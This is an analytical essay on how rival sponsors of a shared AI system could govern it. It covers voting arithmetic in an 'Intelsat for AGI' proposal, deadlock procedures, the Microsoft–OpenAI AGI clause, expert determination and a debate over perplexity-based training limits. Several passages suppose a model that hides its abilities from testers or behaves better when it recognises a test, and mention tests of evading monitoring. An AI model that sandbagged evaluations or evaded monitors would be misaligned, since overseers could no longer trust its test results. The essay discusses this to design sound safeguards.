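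Europe accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States got initial control in exchange for a promise to negotiate definitive arrangements later. Those talks opened in February 1969. A compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis of the final text, which took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself in a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatized in 2001.

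Interim terms let partners start work before they agree on permanent ones, which helps when a technology moves quickly. But replacing Intelsat's interim terms took four years, and the American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The United States also used its early control to choose the type of satellite. In AI, four years covers several generations of models, and some early choices, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed. The United States might also be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expected its dominance in AI to grow, as Forethought acknowledges.

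### The arithmetic of "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal copies Intelsat's weighted votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members, would be allocated 10%. Later buyers could take the remaining 23%. A simple majority settles ordinary business, so the United States would decide it alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, including which company builds the model, what limits apply to its specification, when to deploy it, when to release the weights and whether to amend the treaty.

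MacAskill intends these thresholds to meaningfully constrain American power, and they do if all shares are voted. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision, and the other eight founders together hold 15, for a total of 67%. Losing the support of almost any one of them would therefore force the United States to seek votes from non-founders.

But under Forethought's text, companies that buy equity get no votes. The United States holds 52% of the equity, so its share of the vote reaches two-thirds once voting equity falls to 78% of the total. If companies bought the whole 23%, voting equity would fall to 77%, and the United States could make every major decision alone.

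The proposal sells some of the equity in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. Only 77 percentage points of the equity would have votes on the first day, so the United States would begin with two-thirds of the votes and keep that share until other countries had bought more than one point. During that period it could choose the developer, set the limits on the specification and rewrite the treaty.

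It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty promises non-members a share of the profits and some protections but does not mention influence over decisions. If their equity has no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to hold two-thirds of the votes permanently.

| Which equity votes | Points with votes | US alone | US and all other founders |
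|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All but the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All but the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

As a second safeguard, MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. There are nine founders, so six would have to agree and any four could block a decision, however the equity was divided. But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this requirement and asks for only two-thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, but it would matter a great deal if anyone signed the text. Without an arbitration clause, allies who believed they had a veto would have no way to contest the result outside the vote itself.

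Some of the smaller founders might also not get a seat on the board, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one. If the eight countries split their 15% by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%, and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would have close to 1%.

The draft also leaves unclear what a deadlock would stop. Members must agree by two-thirds on a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models, but the draft has no fallback if they don't. Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the draft, read literally, would let the United States continue training by simple majority while the members argued about the safety policy.

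Restoring the founders' condition to the treaty would fix the worst of this. Another fix, based on Intelsat's rule, would be to require a fixed fraction of the votes that the largest member does not hold. If a major decision needed the United States plus a third of everyone else's votes, the United States would always need allies, no matter who had bought which shares.

### TNK-BP

BP and AAR, a consortium of Russian billionaires, formed the oil company TNK-BP in 2003 as equal owners. It became one of Russia's largest oil producers. Each side held half the seats on the ten-member board, so neither could outvote the other.

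In the spring of 2008 the owners fell out publicly over strategy and the chief executive, Robert Dudley. AAR complained that he ran the company for BP's benefit. Others accused AAR of abandoning the partnership's terms for its own ends, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *TNK-BP (B)*. The tied board kept AAR from removing Dudley, but it could not stop the Russian authorities from denying him a new visa in July. *Dudley to resign as TNK-BP top executive* (Watkins, 2008) reported that he left the country and ran the company from Britain.

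The owners announced a settlement in September. Dudley would resign by the end of the year, and three independent directors would join four from each owner to prevent deadlock. Under the final terms, reported in Process Engineering's *BP finalises Russia JV peace deal*, BP kept the right to nominate the chief executive, subject to the board's approval, and AAR kept the right to appoint the chairman. Large acquisitions, sales and contracts needed a unanimous board, as did projects outside the business plan, so any of the eleven directors could veto them. Either owner could now win votes on ordinary matters with the support of two independents.

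After two quiet years, BP agreed on 14 January 2011 to swap shares with the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and explore the Arctic with it. AAR objected that the shareholders' agreement obliged BP to use TNK-BP as its main vehicle in Russia. At a London hearing on 1 February, BP agreed to freeze the swap until a tribunal had ruled (The Moscow Times, *Amid TNK Spat, BP Freezes Rosneft Deal*, 2011). On 24 March, the tribunal found that the Rosneft deal breached the shareholders' agreement. According to AAR (2011), the ruling barred every part of the deal, and a $1.7 billion dividend to BP was on hold while the dispute lasted.

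BP and Rosneft then offered AAR $32 billion for its half of TNK-BP. AAR refused, and the Rosneft deal collapsed in May. AAR later claimed damages, which Fox Business' *BP and oligarchs face off as $4.9 billion claim looms* put at $4.9 billion. In October the owners made Mikhail Fridman, the leading AAR shareholder, chief executive. Rosneft bought out both BP and AAR in 2013.

The independent directors could not help in 2011 because the dispute concerned what BP did outside the joint venture. An exclusivity clause gave AAR a veto over BP's other business in Russia, and AAR used it. Rival AI sponsors will often want other partners too. If A promises to develop its medical models only through the venture with B, then B has a veto over any medical project A wants to pursue with someone else. That may be a fair exchange for B's data, but A should recognize that it is granting a veto and limit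 the promise by field and date.

### The European fighter

The French manufacturer Dassault led work on the fighter for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) but lacked the votes to control it. France and Germany launched the €100 billion programme in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was to combine a new fighter with drones and a secure data network. Dassault was the prime contractor for the fighter, and Airbus was the main partner on behalf of Germany and Spain. After more than a year of argument, the companies reached an agreement in 2022, and the governments awarded a €3.2 billion contract for research and design. Dassault said the agreement confirmed it as the aircraft's architect.

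The companies had not agreed what this meant. Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, told French lawmakers in April 2025 that his company had a third of the votes and Airbus two-thirds, so the leader could not assign the work. Defense News' *Dassault CEO strikes dark tone on Europe's sixth-gen fighter progress* (2025) also records him attacking "geo return", which gives each country work in proportion to its investment. Trappier preferred the arrangement used for an earlier drone, which six countries built under a French manager. He had an obvious interest in that arrangement, but it is hard to hold a company responsible for a design when its partners can overrule its choice of suppliers.

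That summer, Paris told Berlin that it wanted 80% of the production work, according to DefenseMirror's *France Wants 80 Percent Share in Franco-German FCAS Fighter Project*. Earlier agreements had envisaged an equal split. In early 2026, Airbus head Guillaume Faury blamed the deadlock on different expectations about "what leadership means", FlightGlobal reported.

The partners also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Germany needed neither capability, and asked whether a crewed fighter still made sense for its air force. A vote could have settled whose aircraft everyone would pay for, but the losers would have had little reason to stay in the project.

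Merz and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, tried for months to mediate, but gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The programme had never got past its research phase. Its target for service had already slipped from 2040 to at least 2045 (D'Urso, 2026, *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program*). Other parts of the system, including the data network, are to continue.

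Within days, Airbus and seven other companies announced a consortium to build their own fighter. By late October, Faury was saying that Airbus could instead join the rival British, Japanese and Italian project (Euronews, *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*, 2026). Germany had still not chosen at the end of November. Airbus workers' representatives opposed joining, and internal government papers included warnings of a subordinate role for German industry (Satam, *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*, 2026), so the next project may start with the same question that ended the last one.

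France had already left another European fighter project in 1985, after disputes over design authority and requirements, and built the Rafale alone. This history probably made compromise harder, because Dassault and everyone else knew that it could manage without partners. AI sponsors who name a "lead developer" should therefore list the decisions that the leader can make without a vote, such as the choice of architecture, suppliers and staff. They should also compare their requirements before they sign. If one wants a model for weapons and another wants one for schools, a shared base model with separate versions may be the most they can usefully build together.

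### Do equal partnerships last?

TNK-BP and FCAS were both unusually political, and partnerships that work well get little news coverage. Larger studies give a more mixed picture. In *How to Make a Global Joint Venture Work* (1982), Killing studied 37 joint ventures and found that those run by one parent did better than those whose parents shared the management. In *The Way to Win in Cross-Border Alliances* (1991), Bleeke and Ernst studied 49 alliances and found what looks like the opposite, with evenly owned alliances succeeding 60% of the time, against 31% for the rest.

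These findings are compatible because two companies can own equal halves of a venture, so that neither fears exploitation, and still let one of them run it. Bleeke and Ernst themselves concluded that clear management control mattered more than the split of shares. But with only 49 alliances, a few different outcomes would have closed much of the gap.

Not all the evidence supports the advice to put one parent in charge. In 121 international joint ventures in Hungary, Steensma and Lyles (2000) found that lopsided management control led to conflict between the parents and made failure more likely. Dhanaraj and Beamish (2004), who had the largest sample, followed almost 13,000 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies and found that they were much less likely to survive when the Japanese parent held only a small stake. This may have more to do with the parent's weaker commitment than with unequal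 ownership.

*When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) found that, among 204 electronics joint ventures, those between direct competitors were more likely to fail.

None of these studies settles how A and B should divide their shares. Partners choose their ownership split, so equal ventures may differ from unequal ones in other ways, such as how much the partners trusted each other at the start. Survival also isn't the same as success, since a venture may close because it has done its job or survive because nobody can agree to close it. None of the samples includes an AI venture. The evidence moderately supports equal ownership with one clear operator, and somewhat more strongly supports the view that rivals should expect trouble.

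### Breaking a deadlock

Most joint venture agreements have a procedure for deadlock. The agreement must first define when a deadlock exists, for instance when the same proposal has failed at two meetings two weeks apart. Otherwise a sponsor can declare one after a single failed vote to trigger a procedure that favours it. The agreement also needs a quorum rule for when sponsors stay away. Agreements commonly let those who attend a second meeting decide, although this would be reckless for reserved matters.

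**Escalation** sends the dispute to chief executives or ministers, who can trade it against other business. It is cheap and often works on small disputes, but negotiators who expect it may save their concessions for their bosses to make. It also helps little when the dispute is already the most important matter between the parties, as the French and German leaders found. A time limit helps, but the sponsor that gains from delay, which is B in the dispute over A and B's new model, will always use all of it.

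**A casting vote** ends every tie. If A always holds it, A controls the venture. If it alternates by year, each sponsor will save its controversial proposals for its own year. The sponsors could instead pass the casting vote to the other side each time someone uses it, so A would have to decide whether getting its way on one release is worth giving B the casting vote in the next dispute. B could then try to provoke A into using the vote on something trivial. Casella's *Storable Votes* (2005) develops a related system in which voters can save their votes for the decisions they care about most. A sponsor that controls the agenda can exploit this system in the same way, by inventing issues to make its rival use up its saved votes.

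**Independent directors** are better placed than the holder of a casting vote to judge a dispute on its merits, if they understand it. In an AI project, they would need their own technical staff to avoid depending on whichever sponsor runs the system. Their weak point is appointment, because if both sponsors must agree on each director, either can leave a seat empty and bring the tie back. If both must also agree to reappoint them, directors have a reason to side with each sponsor equally often, whatever the merits. Long single terms and an outside body that fills vacancies would reduce both problems.

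A voting threshold that falls over time, like Intelsat's 60-day rule, gives a minority time to persuade others but not a permanent veto. The larger side can eventually win by waiting, so the rule suits budgets and launches, where delay is harmful and mistakes are tolerable, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

**A fallback** keeps the venture running while the sponsors argue, for example by repeating last year's budget. It also changes the bargain, because a sponsor who can make take-it-or-leave-it proposals gains from a fallback that the other side dislikes (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). Suppose that B's ideal computing budget is 10 and that B minds overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is no budget, A can propose almost 20 and B will accept. If the fallback is last year's 8, B will accept no more than 12. A sponsor that controls the agenda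 will therefore resist a sensible fallback, and a sponsor that is happy with the fallback has no reason to negotiate.

In **final-offer selection**, an outsider chooses between the sponsors' proposals and cannot change either. Each sponsor has a reason to be moderate, because an extreme proposal is likely to lose. This works well when the dispute is over a single number, such as a licence fee. In a long proposal, a sponsor can hide one unreasonable term among twenty reasonable ones, and the outsider cannot remove it without rejecting the whole proposal. The outsider may also have to choose between two unsafe proposals.

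Sponsors may also agree on a buy-sell clause, which ends a deadlock by ending the partnership. The clause affects every negotiation before a deadlock, even if it is never used, because the sponsor with more cash fears it less.

A and B could use several of these together. A dispute over prices or customers might go to the chief executives for ten days and then to an independent director. If they disagree over the computing budget, last year's figure might apply. If they disagree over releasing the new model, they might keep the old version in service and let B's hospitals and a limited number of A's customers try the new one under supervision. That would give A some revenue and B some evidence, while leaving both with a reason to keep negotiating. They should probably have no tie-breaker for publishing the weights, because nobody can undo that.

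## Settling disagreements about facts

A and B cannot find out by voting whether the new model hides its abilities from testers, and a casting vote only adds another opinion. Partners do better to agree in advance which facts matter, who will establish them and what will follow, usually in the form of a trigger.

### How a trigger works

In the earlier example, control of releases passes from A to B if a test shows that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This trigger needs four things, any of which can fail: a defined event (a score on the test), someone to declare that it has happened, someone to check the declaration, and a consequence.

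A vague definition only postpones the argument, as A and B discovered with "appropriate safety testing". But a precise definition can miss what the partners care about. For example, the model might score below the threshold because it recognised the test, or because the testers lacked the skill to bring out its full capabilities. Precise definitions also go out of date, because the partners write them for the models that exist at the time.

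The operator, A, usually has the information needed to declare the event, and may also have the most to lose from it. A could therefore keep control by never calling for the test if no one else can call for it. But if B can call for the test as often as it likes, it can repeat the test until a harmless model is flagged by mistake. Suppose test results are independent and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If the partners require a second positive result before acting, the chance over ten rounds falls to about 2.5%. However, if a single test catches 80% of dangerous models, requiring two positive results catches only 64%. B will want the single test and A the double one, so they should agree on the number and timing of tests before either has seen a result.

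Checking a disputed fact requires access that rivals are reluctant to give each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a deal between the two companies to test each other's models reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Rivals can more easily give access to an outside checker, but the checker needs skilled staff, enough time, and some assurance that the model it examines is the one that will be deployed.

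The consequence of a test result can be too large. If one score decides who runs a business worth billions, both partners will spend heavily to influence it, and borderline results will end in court. The consequence can also come too late, if A is free to release the model while the checker is still working.

### The AGI clause

The best-known trigger in AI was a clause in the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI. The case is only a partial guide for A and B, because Microsoft had a stake and a licence rather than an equal share of a jointly owned system. But the two companies faced a similar problem, because they had made a great deal of money depend on a fact that nobody knew how to establish.

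In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a later account of its structure, OpenAI left it to its non-profit board to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft's licence would not cover anything from that point on. The aim was to keep an investor from owning a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone. The trigger was lopsided because OpenAI stood to gain from AGI's arrival and also decided when it had arrived, with no outside check.

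The charter's definition would have been hard to apply even in good faith. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A system that did nearly all office work but no plumbing might meet the definition by one of these measures but not by another.

In 2023 the partners reportedly agreed on a more measurable test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profit to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information described the documents in December 2024, and Willison quotes its report at second hand. The test had some logic, since it tied the end of the investors' access to the return they had bargained for. But profit is an odd measure of intelligence, because a mediocre system could pass by being popular, while a brilliant one might fail if OpenAI kept it for research.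 The partners could also still disagree about whether OpenAI had passed, because accountants can count past profits, but the *ability* to earn $100 billion is a forecast that depends on prices, competitors and how much OpenAI spends on its next model.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that, under new terms with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. These terms also reduced the consequences of a declaration for Microsoft, which now held about 27% of OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI, but would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. OpenAI was still the only party that could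 declare AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so early, so Microsoft most needed a check on premature declarations.

Outsiders can't judge how well the panel would have worked. In their announcements, the companies described the consequences of a finding in some detail but did not disclose the contractual definition of AGI, who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members, what evidence they would see or whether the loser could challenge their finding. On 27 February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged.

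Two months later the companies dropped the trigger, at least for payments. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its revenue share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. This is clearly true of the payments, but the announcement never mentions AGI and does not cover research methods, so part of the clause could remain in the contract.

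One explanation is that the trigger was unworkable. The partners had already replaced the charter's one-sentence definition with a profit test and then added a panel, and each change suggests that they distrusted the existing arrangement. The sums were also large. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Few finance directors would want any of that revenue to depend on a panel's judgement of whether a machine is generally intelligent. The April announcement praised the new terms for their "greater predictability".

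The other explanation is that the partners wanted different things by then. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies, such as Amazon. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). With exclusivity gone, there was much less for a declaration of AGI to end.

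The commercial explanation fits the timing better, because the companies had kept a vague clause for almost seven years and had reaffirmed it only weeks before. Its vagueness probably explains why they chose dates instead of writing a better definition once they had reopened the terms. Nobody ever declared AGI under the agreement, so the panel was never tested.

Dates work well for terms about money, but not for terms about safety. A and B cannot agree in advance that a model will be safe on 1 January 2030, so they need someone to examine it.

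### Asking an expert

Companies have long used expert determination to value shares and settle accounts. The same procedure could decide whether a model has passed a test or a dataset meets its specification, but most experience with it comes from outside AI.

The partners should appoint the expert before they have a dispute, while neither knows which candidate would favour it. They also need a substitute, and an outside body to fill the post if they can't agree, or one of them can block the process by rejecting every name. Independent experts are harder to find in AI than in accounting, because many of the people who can test a leading model have worked for a leading lab or depend on one for access. A long retainer that both partners pay equally and neither can cancel alone would help keep the expert independent.

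The question put to the expert should be narrow enough that the expert does not decide the partners' goals for them. "Is this version safe?" is too broad, but an expert can answer "Does this version exceed 30% on this test when the testers have two weeks and may retrain the model?"

*Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2017, shows how far a party may try to expand an expert's role. Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business for no money up front, subject to a later adjustment for working capital. The contract shielded the seller from most claims after the sale, but Westinghouse claimed more than $2 billion through the adjustment, largely by arguing that the seller's past accounting had been improper. It wanted the contract's independent auditor to decide the claim. The court held that the auditor could decide only narrow disputes over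 changes in the accounts since signing. An AI sponsor could similarly ask a safety tester to rule that its partner's whole training method is unsound.

An expert testing an AI system may need its weights, training records and earlier versions, as well as access to the engineers who built it. The operator controls all of this and may refuse to share it on grounds of trade secrecy. The agreement can address this by letting the expert treat a refusal as a failed test. Both sponsors should see a draft of the findings and have a few days to point out mistakes, but neither should see enough of the test to train the next model to pass it.

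English law makes an expert's determination hard to challenge. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the Court of Appeal refused to reopen an accounting firm's determination merely because it might be wrong. A party can challenge a determination if the expert was dishonest or materially departed from the instructions. Valuing shares in the wrong company would therefore be grounds for a challenge, but valuing the right shares badly would not. Partners can agree to widen these grounds to include obvious error, though this may slow the process. If the loser ignores the determination, the winner normally has to sue for breach of contract, because it is not an arbitration award.

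Such strict finality suits payments. If an expert finds that the project reached a milestone on 1 June, the payment can go ahead and the question can stay closed. But a finding that a model is safe should expire, because the developers will change the model and other people will discover new ways to misuse it. A and B could agree that each safety finding expires after six months, and that either sponsor can reopen it sooner with evidence the expert had not seen.

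The expert may also be unable to tell. This is quite likely if B is right that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because a safe model and a deceptive one would then both pass. The agreement should allow "unknown" as an answer and specify what follows from it. B has to prove danger if "unknown" means release, and A has to prove safety if it means delay. This choice may affect more releases than any threshold the partners write down.

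States can use experts too. India and Pakistan, for example, provided for a neutral expert in the Indus Waters Treaty. An AI model might eventually be faster for routine questions, if both sponsors trusted it.

### Making the partners reveal what they know

Some facts are obvious to both partners but hard to prove to anyone else. Suppose partner A builds an improvement for partner B's medical customers. Engineers on both sides can tell whether it is worth 10 to B or only 4, but the difference depends on many small details of quality that no outsider could assess. If B pays whatever it says the improvement is worth, B will always say 4, and A will have little reason to do careful work.

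In *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988), Moore and Repullo showed that a contract can get partners to report truthfully by making them play a game. In a simplified version, B reports the value of the improvement. If B reports 10, it pays A 9. If B reports 4, it pays A 3, unless A challenges the report. After a challenge, B pays a fine of 8 to an outsider and may then buy the improvement for 6. If B buys, the outsider passes the fine on to A. If B refuses, A must also pay a fine of 8.

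| What happens | B gets if the value is 10 | B gets if the value is 4 | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reports 10 | 1 | −5 | 9 |
| B reports 4 and A accepts | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| B reports 4, A challenges, B buys | −4 | −10 | 14 |
| B reports 4, A challenges, B refuses | −8 | −8 | −8 |

After a challenge, B buys at 6 if the improvement is worth 10 and refuses if it is worth 4, so B's choice reveals the true value. A therefore gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging an honest report. B can foresee this, so B reports the value truthfully, whether it is 10 or 4. In theory, nobody ever pays a fine and no court has to learn the value.

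Maskin and Tirole used this idea in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) to question how much contractual gaps matter. Partners may be unable to describe future inventions, but if they can foresee the range of possible payoffs, they can agree to fill in the descriptions later and use such a game to keep each other honest. Under the paper's assumptions, the gaps then leave them no worse off. If real partners could do this, much of the earlier argument about who should hold residual control rights would lose its force.

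The assumptions are demanding. One is that the partners can commit not to renegotiate. If B refuses to buy at 6, the improvement is still worth 10 to B, so the two sides could agree on a new price of 5. B would then end up with −3, which is better than the −4 it gets by buying immediately after the challenge. So B refuses, A ends up with −3 instead of 14, and A would have done better not to challenge the lie. People who run a project together every day would find it very hard to keep a promise never to renegotiate.

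The Moore–Repullo game has another weakness. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that truthful reporting can break down if each partner's information about the value is even slightly unreliable. If B always told the truth, A would take a low report as a sign that B had seen something A had missed. A would then hesitate to challenge the report, even when its own engineers thought the value was high, so B could safely lie.

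### Fines in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr, Holden and Wilkening tested the idea with people in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018). Participants traded as buyers and sellers under rules like those above, with reports, challenges, fines and a second offer. In one version both sides knew exactly what the good was worth, and in the other they were slightly uncertain.

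Even with perfect information, a substantial number of buyers lied because they doubted that the other side would respond rationally. In the game above, a little doubt is enough to make lying worthwhile. If the improvement is worth 10, B gains on average by lying whenever it thinks there is more than a 45% chance that A will let the lie pass. A has reason to let it pass if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will refuse the second offer. When the experimenters added uncertainty about the good's value, lies became more frequent and persisted for longer.

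In experiments by Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, the seller first chose how much effort to put in, which the buyer could observe but could not prove to a court. When sellers challenged a buyer's false report, angry buyers often punished them by turning down the second offer, at a cost to themselves. Many sellers learned not to challenge false reports, which left buyers free to lie and sellers with little reason to work hard. In an early version of the research, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), participants who could opt out of the arrangement did so in most cases.

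The fines let B take revenge at little loss to itself. In the game above, B loses 4 by refusing the second offer, while A loses 22. Raising the fine from 8 to 20 makes lying riskier, but A would then lose 46 if B refused, while B would still lose only 4. A government that has just lost face in public might consider that loss worthwhile.

Later designs did better. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr, Powell and Wilkening accounted for people's taste for retaliation and achieved high rates of truth-telling. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), Chen, Holden and colleagues had good results, even with imperfect information, using a design in which both sides report simultaneously. The approach remains viable, but these were laboratory games for modest sums, and nobody appears to have tried such a design between companies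 that share an AI system.

A and B could try a small version for questions about past work, such as whether a sponsor cleaned its data carefully. It would not help with B's suspicion about the new model, because neither sponsor knows whether the suspicion is true. A bet is more natural than a fine when partners disagree about a fact and neither knows the answer.

### When rivals dispute the measure

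Even a competent, honest expert can only apply the measure that the partners have chosen, and rivals may be unable to agree on one. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over such a measure. They were trying to define the kind of event that a shared agreement would need to specify, although they don't own a system together and the proposed limits would apply to each lab's own models.

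On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a large body of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. To calculate it, developers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then exponentiate the average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the average itself, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 0.69 in this example using natural logarithms.

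Pachocki wants developers to accept "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as finding a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not set the first limit or its starting date. He considers the matter urgent because he thinks AI could help to produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

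Davidmanheim (2026) objected the same day, pointing out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score for each token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. They are probably right about the arithmetic, since developers can divide by characters instead of tokens. But developers would also have to agree on the text, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that different training data also change the scores.

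Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

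Models with almost the same loss can differ in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. In OpenAI's own chart, thezvi also found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

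Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would react. A lab could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model remained just as capable. Or it could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

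This is a convincing argument against relying on loss alone. But Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two scientists are closer than the headlines suggest. They mainly disagree about which measurements to use. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they require far more judgement than loss does, and a lab has more room to argue about the result. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the labs to verify the figures. That seems essential, since each company has so far relied on a measure it calculates itself.

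Machines can count computing power automatically, but as training becomes more efficient, a model can become dangerous without reaching a computing threshold that looked strict when the partners signed. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used computing power for a separate trigger, which would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before AGI was declared. Microsoft's models would then be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the leading systems of the day. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outsiders' estimates.

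Another proposal, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is that labs wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The delay would start when training ends, which is much easier to observe than a model's intelligence, although a lab that trains continuously could still dispute when that happened.

### Tests for a good trigger

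Partners can test a trigger before they sign. Most of these checks take a few days, which is cheap compared with a dispute.

- Run it on old models. If the trigger would have stopped a weaker model and passed a stronger one, the partners have chosen the wrong measure or need a second one.
- Give the definition and a dozen invented cases to two specialists who have not spoken to each other. If they disagree about several cases, so will the partners, and with more money at stake.
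- Pay a team to cheat. Its job is to move the score without changing the model's real abilities, in both directions, since one sponsor may want the event to happen early and the other may want it never to happen.
- Ask what happens if everyone does nothing. The operator may not call for the test, the tester may close, or the test may become obsolete. Each case needs a default that the sponsor responsible for the delay would not enjoy.
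- Work out what one more point on the test is worth. If A loses 100 when the score reaches 50, then A will fight very hard over the difference between 49 and 50. If A instead loses 10 at each of ten steps, no single point is worth so much.
- Check whether the partners can reverse the consequence. A mistaken trigger that delays a release for a month is a nuisance. One that publishes the weights is permanent, and should require much stronger evidence.

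A and B might then replace "appropriate safety testing" with a rule like this. The operator must give each new version to a named tester within a week of finishing training. The tester has 30 days and uses some tests that neither sponsor has seen. If the version scores below a lower threshold, A may release it. If it scores above a higher threshold, B decides whether to release it, and either sponsor can ask for one new test after 90 days. If the score falls between the two thresholds, or the tester cannot tell whether the model is behaving differently under test, only B's hospitals and a limited group of A's customers may use the version, under supervision. The same limits apply if the tester misses the deadline, until the results arrive.

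A will want the middle range to be narrow, because A loses sales whenever a harmless model scores in that range. B will want it to be wide, because the tests will miss some problems. They can bargain over the range's two limits before the model exists, when neither knows what it will score.

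## A decision rule for sponsors with different beliefs and goals

A and B can vote on a release or send a test to an expert, but no board can vote on every choice a running system makes. Each hour the system may have to decide whose job to run first, or how to divide its computers between a hospital and a software customer. The sponsors could put part of their bargain into the rule it uses to make these choices. A small and almost entirely theoretical body of mathematical work covers what that rule should be when the sponsors want different things and also disagree about how the world works.

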